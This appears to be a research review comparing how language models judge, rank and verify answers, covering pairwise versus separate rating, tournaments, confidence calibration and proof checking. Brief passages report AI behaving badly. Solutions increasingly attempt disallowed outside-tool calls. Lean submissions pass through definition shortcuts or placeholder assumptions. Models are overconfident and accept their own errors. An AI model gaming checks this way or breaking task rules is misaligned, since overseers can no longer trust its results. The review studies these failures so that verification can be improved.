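Ties seem to be common in the patch experiment too. In all five printed examples, the pointwise rankings mostly follow the order in which the model wrote the patches, as they would if many ratings were tied. Comparison found real differences in some of these cases. In one, it chose a patch that corrected a misleading error message over one that only added help text. But in another, it chose an elaborate two-file patch that broke something else over a small correct one. This resembles the bias toward impressive-looking answers that Tripathi and colleagues found in chat responses.

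### How much of the gap comes from ties

The way a study counts ties can make comparison look far better than it is. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 pairs of programs, each with one right and one wrong program. The model picked the right program 86.2% of the time when it compared the two directly. When it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each program alone, it got both verdicts right for only 59.2% of the pairs, a measure that counts a tie, where both programs get the same verdict, as a failure.

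These figures measure different things. A coin flip would choose the right program 50% of the time but would get two verdicts right only 25% of the time. The study also reports that the model accepted 96.4% of the right programs and rejected 62.2% of the wrong ones, which is enough to work out the rest:

| Separate verdicts on the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Accepts the right program and rejects the wrong one | 59.2% |
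| Accepts both | 37.2% |
| Rejects both | 3.0% |
| Rejects the right program and accepts the wrong one | 0.6% |

If a coin flip settles the pairs with equal verdicts, separate judging picks the right program 59.2% + 20.1% = 79.3% of the time, which cuts the advantage of comparison from about 27 points to about 7. Separate judging almost never puts the wrong program first, and its main fault is accepting both programs.

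Zhou and colleagues also built a full selection system. Gemini wrote 20 programs for each of 192 competition problems and compared each with four others chosen at random, and the system ranked them with the Bradley–Terry model. A single program was correct 61% of the time (pass@1), and at least one of the 20 was correct on 83% of the problems (pass@20). The top-ranked program was correct 72% of the time, so comparison closed half of the gap.

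On the 64 hardest problems, the top-ranked program was correct 23% of the time after about 40 comparisons per problem. Judging each program separately 14 times reached 26% from the same pool, but took 280 calls. The paper compares that 26% with the 50% its system reached after three rounds of rewriting, although rewriting had also improved the programs. In a fairer test, the researchers let the version that judged programs separately rewrite them too. It reached 41%, and 33% of its programs were correct, compared with 36% in the system that used comparisons. So comparison was better for choosing programs, and it needed far fewer calls.

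### Why some errors survive repetition

Buvanesh and colleagues use algebra to separate the ordering errors that repetition removes from those that recur. For one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, Z is 1 when the judge ranks the wrong one higher and 0 when it ranks the right one higher, and p is the probability that Z is 1.

The average of Z is p. Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the average of Z² is also p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

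Var(Z) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

Rearranging,

p = p² + p(1 − p).

An ideal judge would have an average of 0, so p is the judge's distance from the ideal and p² is the squared bias. The other term is the variance, which measures how much the order changes from one run to the next.

Suppose the judge misorders one pair 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. It is equally inconsistent on both, with a variance of 0.21, but the squared bias is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.49 for the second. Now suppose it judges each pair several times, independently, and the majority decides.

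| Judgements per pair | Wrong order, p = 0.3 | Wrong order, p = 0.7 | Variance, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 22% | 78% | 0.17 |
| 11 | 8% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 25 | 2% | 98% | 0.02 |

Repeating the comparison makes the judge more consistent on both pairs, which corrects its verdict on the first but reinforces its error on the second. Averaging ratings instead of counting votes has the same effect, as in the earlier example of a judge that keeps overlooking a flaw.

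Suppose that 90% of a judge's pairs are like the first and 10% are like the second. Its overall error starts at 34%, falls to about 11% after 25 judgements and can never go below 10%. Over those 25 judgements, squared bias falls slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10, but its share of the error rises from 38% to 85% because variance falls much faster.

Buvanesh and colleagues found this pattern in real judgements. After 20 rounds of rating, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ordering error, depending on the model and the benchmark. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds, squared bias changed by at most 8%, while variance fell by 19% to 28%. They extrapolate the variance curve to estimate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error. Even without this extrapolation, the flat bias curve suggests that asking the same judge again will bring little improvement.

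Bias in this sense was higher when the model rated solutions one at a time than when it rated them together. Part of that difference may come from ties, because the formula counts a tie between a right and a wrong solution as an error. A judge that gives every solution a 10 would therefore have the worst possible bias, even though picking at random from each tied pair would select the right solution half the time.

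### Random groups of four

Buvanesh and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method, SCORPIO. In each round, the software splits the solutions into random groups of four, and the model rates all four in one prompt. A solution's final score is the average of its ratings over all rounds. With 128 solutions, a round takes 32 calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 8,128.

The researchers tested SCORPIO on HMMT, LiveCodeBench v6 and a set of 100 puzzles, with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each choosing among 128 of its own solutions. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of V1 or repeated separate ratings, whichever did better. It matched the better method's best accuracy with 17% to 41% less computation.

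On the programming problems, all three methods reached about the same best accuracy. Singh and colleagues had reported a clear advantage for V1 over separate ratings on this kind of problem, but their pointwise version rated each program only once. The advantage largely disappeared when the pointwise version could use its budget to rate programs repeatedly. Ties and noise in the single ratings probably explain the difference, but this isn't proven, because the number of solutions and one of the models also differed.

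The HMMT problem on which 67 of the 128 solutions gave the wrong answer 576 suggests why groups of four can do better than pairs. If one of these 67 solutions is paired with another solution at random, the two answers differ 48% of the time. In a random group of four, at least one of the other three answers is different 86% of the time, and in a group of eight this would rise to 99%. When the wrong solution was rated in groups, 17 of its 20 ratings (85%) were low, which is close to the 86% we would expect if disagreement prompts the model to look for the mistake.

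Larger groups also make each prompt harder, because the model has more solutions to check. On the programming problems, groups of eight had higher bias than smaller groups, but they reduced variance faster for the same money because each call produced more ratings. The researchers chose groups of four as a compromise.

SCORPIO keeps the information that V1 discards, averaging ratings from different groups as if a 7 in one group meant about the same as a 7 in another. This would not work if the ratings had no common meaning at all, although the random mixing probably evens out some differences between groups. The results therefore suggest that ratings from separate prompts can be compared, at least for solutions to the same problem.

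Even so, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128 across the two models and three benchmarks. With V1 and GPT-OSS-20B, the selection gap on programming problems grew from about 5 points with eight solutions to 11 with 128. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but the model doesn't get correspondingly better at finding one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, still had a gap of about 9 points on command-line tasks. In that test, however, it read summaries of its attempts, which may have left out the details that separated success from failure.

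### Choosing solutions before they are finished

Selection errors matter more when the model builds on what it selects. In one experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues had the model rate unfinished solutions and drop the lowest-rated quarter at each stage. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B scored 10 points higher this way than with the best earlier search method. Rating each unfinished solution three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across the models and benchmarks.

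They also studied a method in which the model repeatedly combines several of its solutions into new ones. Increasing the pool from eight solutions to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, the share of solutions that included an attempt to call an outside tool, which the rules did not allow, grew from 5.8% to 40% after repeated combination. Keeping only the better-rated half after each round almost eliminated these solutions and raised accuracy on the problem from 40% to 87%.

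The same process can make answers worse when the judge is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tried their system on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. After two rounds of selection and rewriting, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3%. It rose in mathematics, biology and physics but fell in the humanities and social sciences, where there were only eight questions.

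### Which opponents to choose

Studies disagree about whether pairing closely matched answers is better than pairing them at random. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of the LiveCodeBench v6 problems with V1, compared with 72.5% with random pairs. Buvanesh and colleagues made the same comparison on the same benchmark and model, but found that random pairs reduced variance faster and had a similar or lower ordering error at large budgets. V1's pairing had lower bias on the programming problems but higher bias on HMMT.

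The first result amounts to five problems out of 131, which chance could easily produce. The studies also measured different outcomes. Singh and colleagues checked whether the top program was correct, and a tournament can pick a correct program while ranking the rest badly. Buvanesh and colleagues averaged the error over all pairs of right and wrong solutions. They also used 128 solutions instead of 16, and the average rating instead of the share of wins. A share of wins depends on the strength of the opponents, so random pairing may distort it more than an average rating.

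Close matches are informative when errors are independent and the opponent's strength is well estimated. But language models are least consistent on close matches, which fits the higher variance that Buvanesh and colleagues measured. Choosing which solutions to compare may still be worthwhile when there are few solutions and the budget is small, but the evidence that it beats random pairing is weak.

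A knockout tournament takes even less compute, since eight solutions need only seven matches. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) compared tournament formats on 300 chess problems. GPT-5.2 gave eight answers to each problem, which asked it to complete a legal move, and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. GPT-5.2 got 57.3% right with a single answer, and at least one of its eight answers was right on 80% of the problems.

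| Format | Matches | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Every pair | 28 | 75.7% |

The judge picked the right answer in 87.9% of matches between a right and a wrong one. If only one of the eight answers is right, it must win three matches to be chosen, which happens 0.879³ = 68% of the time if the judge's errors are independent. If several answers are right, one can still win after another is knocked out. Guan and Du prefer single elimination because it needs fewer comparisons, but comparing every pair would have solved 17 more problems out of 300.

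### Comparing one aspect at a time

The question the judge is asked can matter more than the number of answers in the prompt. Guan and Du's method runs a knockout in which the judge compares two answers at a time, using five prompts that each cover one aspect, such as logical soundness or calculation errors. A vote decides each match. Each prompt is run twice, with the answers in both orders, to offset position bias, so a knockout between eight answers takes 70 calls over seven matches.

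They compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the judge picks the better answer overall, repeating the comparison five times. In the other, it looks at each answer alone and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each aspect. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers when GPT-5.2 wrote them and GPT-5-mini judged them.

| Problems | General comparison | Separate verdicts by aspect | Comparison by aspect |
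|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 69.3% | 78.0% | 82.7% |
| HMMT mathematics | 31.2% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| Legal chess moves | 61.7% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Comparison by aspect did best, but separate verdicts by aspect beat general comparison on all four tests, and in nine of ten cases across two answering models and five tests. Telling the judge what to look for therefore helped more than showing it two answers side by side. Ties may again explain part of comparison's remaining advantage, since five yes-or-no verdicts allow only six possible scores. Separate verdicts also took fewer calls, 40 for eight answers.

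The results were similar when one model both wrote and judged the answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing answers by aspect instead of judging each one separately raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.7% on HMMT and from 62.0% to 73.0% on the chess moves. With GPT-5-mini, the gains were 6.5 and 4.3 points.

GPT-5.2 wrote 16 answers to each HMMT problem. On 57% of the problems, none of the 16 answers was correct. The tournament failed to pick a correct answer that was among the 16 on only 1.1% of the problems, compared with 12.7% on Humanity's Last Exam.

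### Asking a different model

Changing the judge can improve results more than changing the format. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses TMAX-9B, a small model for command-line work. At each step, the model proposes eight actions and a judge picks one to run. Without a judge, the agent completed 50.0% of its tasks.

Having TMAX-9B judge all eight of its own proposals in one prompt raised the agent's task completion rate to 51.0%. Rating the proposals separately did only slightly better, and comparing every pair raised the rate to 54.8%. TMAX-9B wrote about 125,700 tokens of judgements per task when comparing pairs, compared with 7,000 when rating separately and 600 with the single prompt. When the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol judged all eight proposals in one prompt, the agent completed 68.0% of its tasks, a gain of 17 points over TMAX-9B with the single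 prompt, compared with about 4 points from comparing pairs.

Buvanesh and colleagues measured how changing the judge affects ordering errors. Qwen3.5-4B wrote the solutions, and either the same model or GPT-OSS-20B rated them in groups of four over 20 rounds.

| Problems | Judge | Ordering error | Correct solution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.17 | 67.6% |
| HMMT | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.07 | 75.0% |
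| LiveCodeBench v6 | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.23 | 57.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.13 | 71.6% |

Bias also fell, although more rounds with the original judge had not reduced it. But Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the writer, reduced bias too, so the improvement may come as much from using a more capable judge as from using a different one.

On the programming problems, Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B when judging Qwen's solutions, but the two judges disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Only Qwen was right on 6.2% of all pairs, and only Gemma on 7.7%. Because each judge was right on some pairs that the other got wrong, combining them might correct some errors that neither would correct by repeating its own judgement. The researchers did not test this.

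*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides direct evidence that models overlook their own mistakes. It asked models to judge answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjustment for the judge, the writer and the dataset, every judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself. The judges saw no author labels, so labels can't explain this result. One possible explanation is a gap in knowledge, which could cause both the mistake and the failure to spot it.

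*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were too willing to accept wrong solutions from related models, as well as their own. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from having a model from another family check it. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, the gains were smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar.

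Other models can also help without reading the candidate answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 answers to each problem, and then a panel of four models, including Qwen, solved the problem afresh. The software chose the answer that most of the panel reached. On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, this method picked a correct answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among the 12 answers and 62.2% for having a model score them. The best possible choice would have been correct 79.1% of the time.

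Part of this advantage comes from the panel's ability to solve the problems. On the 2024 AIME contest, the panel's own answers were right 70.0% of the time, while Qwen's 12 attempts included a right answer on only 56.7% of the problems. Agreement also fails when the models share a mistake. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, all the panel members gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

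## Deciding whether a single answer is correct

A tournament always produces a winner, even when every answer in it is wrong, as was the case for more than half of the HMMT problems in Guan and Du's test. To catch these cases, the judge has to be able to reject the winner, which requires judging that answer against a threshold.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 10 right. A judge checks each answer separately, accepting 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 9 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so only 25% of the accepted answers are right.

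The same judge would do well at comparison. Given one right and one wrong answer, and assuming independent errors, it would accept only the right one 63% of the time, accept only the wrong one 3% of the time, and give both the same verdict 34% of the time. If a coin flip breaks the ties, it picks the right answer in 80% of pairs. The results differ because half the answers in these pairs are right, compared with one in ten of the 100.

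In general, let b be the share of all answers that are right (the base rate), t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

The table keeps t at 90% and f at 30% and changes only the base rate.

| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
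|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 25% | 98% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% | 44% |

When a judge accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f, where t is the share of right answers the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. This ratio is 3 here, whatever the base rate. If 10% of answers are right, one acceptance raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. A second would raise them to 1:1 if the judge's errors were independent, but a judge that overlooks a flaw once will often overlook it again.

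When right answers are rare, accepting fewer wrong answers matters more than accepting every right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised reward model, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The two models' error rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. But if 10% of answers were right, 22% of the answers accepted at the first model's error rates would be right, compared with 77% at the second's.

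*When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example, this is 25% − 10% = 15 points. If a model keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one, its accuracy approaches 25%. In tests of 144 model pairings, verifier gain predicted the improvement better with ten attempts than with three. A judge can therefore more than double a model's accuracy even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. This means that many false acceptances aren't enough to show that a judge has no standard.

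### Asking for a probability

A judge can give the probability that an answer is right instead of a yes or no. If the probabilities are calibrated, a user can set the pass mark according to how harmful a mistake would be.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced two probabilities for a model to estimate. P(True) is the probability that an answer the model has proposed is true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that it can answer the question at all. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Models estimated P(True) better when they saw several of their own answers before judging one of them. This was an early sign that seeing other answers can help a model judge whether a single answer is correct, as well as rank several.

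Researchers can read P(True) from the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False", much as they do for yes-or-no verdicts. More often they ask the model to write a number, which works even when the developer hides token probabilities. To test the numbers, they can use the Brier score, which rewards honesty. Suppose a model believes that an answer has a probability q of being right but states p. Its expected score is

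q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models. Some questions were unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human tester, but five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a score of 0.143. Its stated confidence must therefore have separated some right answers from wrong ones.

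Models do much worse at predicting success on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its estimate for each. The researchers then removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated. Within three weeks, the model settled nine of the remaining 87.

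| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it settled 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a probability of 50%. The probabilities still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70.

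The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because the model picked the conjectures using its own estimates, which favours those it overestimated. It also made its forecasts before attempting any proofs. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning and confidence in a finished answer separately, because the model has different information at each point. After the attempts, the system was much better at recognising failure than it had been at predicting it. It used separate copies of the model to review the work, and claimed no solution to any of the 75 conjectures that stayed open.

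Related versions of the same model were close to calibrated on easier tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, whereas some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9% confidence and 97.1% accuracy on a chart-reading quiz. A stated confidence of 80% can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy on different tasks, which supports the version of the strong claim that says a score's meaning does not carry over from one task to another.

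On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is almost no guide to whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the question in its title. Five of them were no more accurate, or were less accurate, when they reported higher confidence. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of questions tied to particular languages and cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. More reasoning does not always make confidence more reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less well calibrated on logic problems after solving them than before.

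Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that states confidence p earns a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This reward is the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between p and that score, so the model earns the most on average when p is its honest estimate of the chance that it is right. The training reduced overconfident errors without making the model's reasoning less accurate.

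Written confidence can still lose information, just as whole-number scores do. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, on coding problems, models mostly stated the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers, even after calibration training. The paper's method, CREDO, reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that probability directly. It had the best calibration of the methods compared.

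### Accepting one's own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing an answer sometimes made it worse.

Since then, models have learned to check their work while they solve a problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

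When a model corrects errors as it works, a later check of its final answers tests it only on the errors it missed. Suppose its first attempts are wrong on 40 of 100 problems, and it fixes 30 of them before giving its final answers. If it then judges the ten remaining wrong answers to be correct, its false acceptance rate is 100%, even though it caught three-quarters of its mistakes.

Such selection could help explain why, in the same study, models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other model families. A high rate of accepting its own errors therefore shows that a model gains little from rechecking its answers, but it doesn't show that the model has no standard for judging them.

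A model is also likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on wrong answers of varying plausibility. The model accepted 31% of the most plausible ones, 11% of less plausible ones and 2% of unrelated ones, while accepting at least 97% of right answers. Even this small model could usually judge whether a single answer to the questions tested was correct. When the model's own answers were wrong, a probe of its internal activations predicted whether it would detect the error with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.655 for its stated confidence.

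*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to check their own solutions. They became much more accurate at this, and better at judging another model's solutions. But checking answers is still a problem, as *Verification Mirage* found with medical images.

### Checking a proof without a reference

A verdict on a proof can come from the model's own judgement, from a reference solution or marking scheme, or from software that checks the proof mechanically. Only the first tests whether the model has a standard of its own.

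*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested whether six models could tell if a proof was correct. The models were given one olympiad problem and one proof at a time, with no reference solution. Human experts had already marked the proofs, and anything short of a complete proof counted as incorrect. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

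This is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot judge a single answer, but the verdicts are not reliable enough to trust when correct proofs are rare. If a judge is right on 87.7% of correct proofs and the same share of incorrect ones, and only 10% of the proofs are correct, then 44% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

How strictly a model judges a proof also depends on the wording of the prompt. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made the judges reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues found that judges that accepted bad proofs often repeated the faulty argument or supplied a missing step themselves. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

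With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 errors at least once, but with the strictest prompt alone it found only 108. The model could therefore detect most of the errors, but not reliably with one general instruction. Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt led the model to report an error would also reject too many correct proofs, so the researchers collected a separate set of 12 judgements per proof and accepted the proof if at least eight were favourable. This method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one benchmark from 75.5% to 85.2%.

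Giving a proof an exact mark is harder than deciding whether it is correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models to mark them out of 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and larger disagreements count more. Without a reference, no model's agreement with the human marks exceeded 0.53, while two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Part of the gap may arise because the models don't know the marking conventions, since a judge can find an error without knowing how many points to deduct for it.

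Frontier models can also find flaws in research proofs. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read single proofs from machine-learning papers and rated their worst defect from 0 to 10. Some came from withdrawn papers in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and others were proofs that reviewers had described as correct. A flawed proof got a higher severity score than a sound one with probability 0.81. The proofs were of different theorems, so the scores were somewhat comparable across questions, contrary to the strong claim. The prompt may have helped, because it described what each part of the scale meant and included a warning that every published proof has small gaps.

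Confirming that a whole paper is free of errors is much harder than finding a single error. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested 11 models on 200 papers with 717 known issues. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of the issues, but it found every issue in only 46% of the papers. It described 42.0% of the issues exactly right, including their severity. Models were better at finding errors in formal results than at noticing when a paper's text claimed more than its mathematics supported.

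A judge can make its acceptances more reliable by declining to rule on some answers. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certified 105 of 185 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 96 of those (91%) were correct.

### Training a verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model specifically to mark single proofs without a reference solution. Experts scored a set of proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier wrote a list of problems and then a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, it earned

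1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invents the flaws it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Expert ratings would be stronger evidence that the criticisms improved.

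The model that wrote the proofs had the familiar weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The self-assessment is judged by how close its score is to the verifier's and whether its criticisms are real. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model gets no reward for calling it perfect, but gets 0.24 for admitting the flaw and describing it accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets some reward for being honest about a failed proof and more for fixing it.

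On the hardest problems, the final model kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. If each check has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it passes 53% of the time. A proof whose only flaw is one the model can never detect always passes.

Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest whose best human score that year was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs of the others. These results count heavily against the strong claim, since the model gave useful absolute verdicts on its own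 work without a reference. However, it needed special training to do so, and the problems came from contests with known standards of proof.

### Marking against a reference

A judge that has a reference solution doesn't have to work out what a correct proof would look like. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models a reference solution in the prompt and asked them for pass-or-fail verdicts on olympiad proofs. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

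Grayzel also ran three cheaper models on 1,000 proofs, of which 34% deserved to pass. The last column of the table shows what their error rates would produce if only 10% of the proofs deserved to pass.

| Judge | Good proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Passes that are correct | Same, if 10% of proofs are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 28% | 64% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 10% | 82% | 49% |
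| Majority of three models | 91% | 16% | 74% | 38% |
| All three models agree | 78% | 7% | 86% | 56% |

Gemma's error rates are close to those of the invented judge at the start of this section. Answers that all three models pass are the most likely to be correct, but about one in seven is still wrong on the benchmark, and nearly half would be wrong at the lower base rate.

Judges have more trouble with partial credit, even with a reference. *RealMath-Eval* had four models mark 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in exams, with a reference answer and a step-by-step marking scheme to work from. As a control, the same models marked 224 language-model solutions to the same problems. Experts supplied the correct marks for both sets.

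| Judge | Exact mark, students | Wrong by 2 or more, students | Exact mark, models | Wrong by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

The mean squared error of the models' marks on student work ranged from 2.67 for Qwen to 7.57 for DeepSeek. When a second person marked 50 of the student solutions, the mean squared error between the two people's marks was 0.18. They gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more, so an unclear marking scheme can't explain the models' errors.

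One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified the mistake but gave credit for later steps that followed from it, awarding 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Another student stated the sides of a triangle without deriving them, and Gemini assumed the missing algebra and gave full marks instead of 9 out of 14. Naik and colleagues saw the same tendency to complete an argument for the writer.

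Telling Gemini to verify the solution before marking it raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Rewriting 72 badly marked solutions in a standard style fixed only 11% of the large errors, so untidy writing was not their main cause.

So the same mark from the same judge was less reliable for students' solutions than for models', which partly supports the claim that scores lack a stable meaning. But in the trigonometry example the judge identified the error, and the disagreement was over how many marks to deduct for it. *RealMath-Eval* also did not test whether comparing students' solutions would have given better marks.

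Ospanov and colleagues found similar differences in strictness. They gave each model a reference and a marking scheme, and took its most common mark over 16 runs. Gemini 3 Pro marked 1.38 points too high on average and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.62 points too low. To correct this, their method MABGrader has the model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. The model then rates how fair each defence is, with more ratings for the promising marks. This cut Gemini's average error in strictness to 0.34 points and raised its agreement with the human marks from 0.45 to 0.63. The method compares possible marks for one proof, so it gains from comparison without needing a second proof.

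### Mechanical checks

Software can check some answers without a model's opinion. Tests can show that a program fails, but a program that passes may still fail on inputs the tests leave out. Mathematicians can write a proof as code in Lean, a proof assistant, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

A careless set-up can still accept submissions that aren't real proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) blocks such shortcuts with a separate program that checks that each submission proves exactly the original formal statement, using only permitted assumptions.

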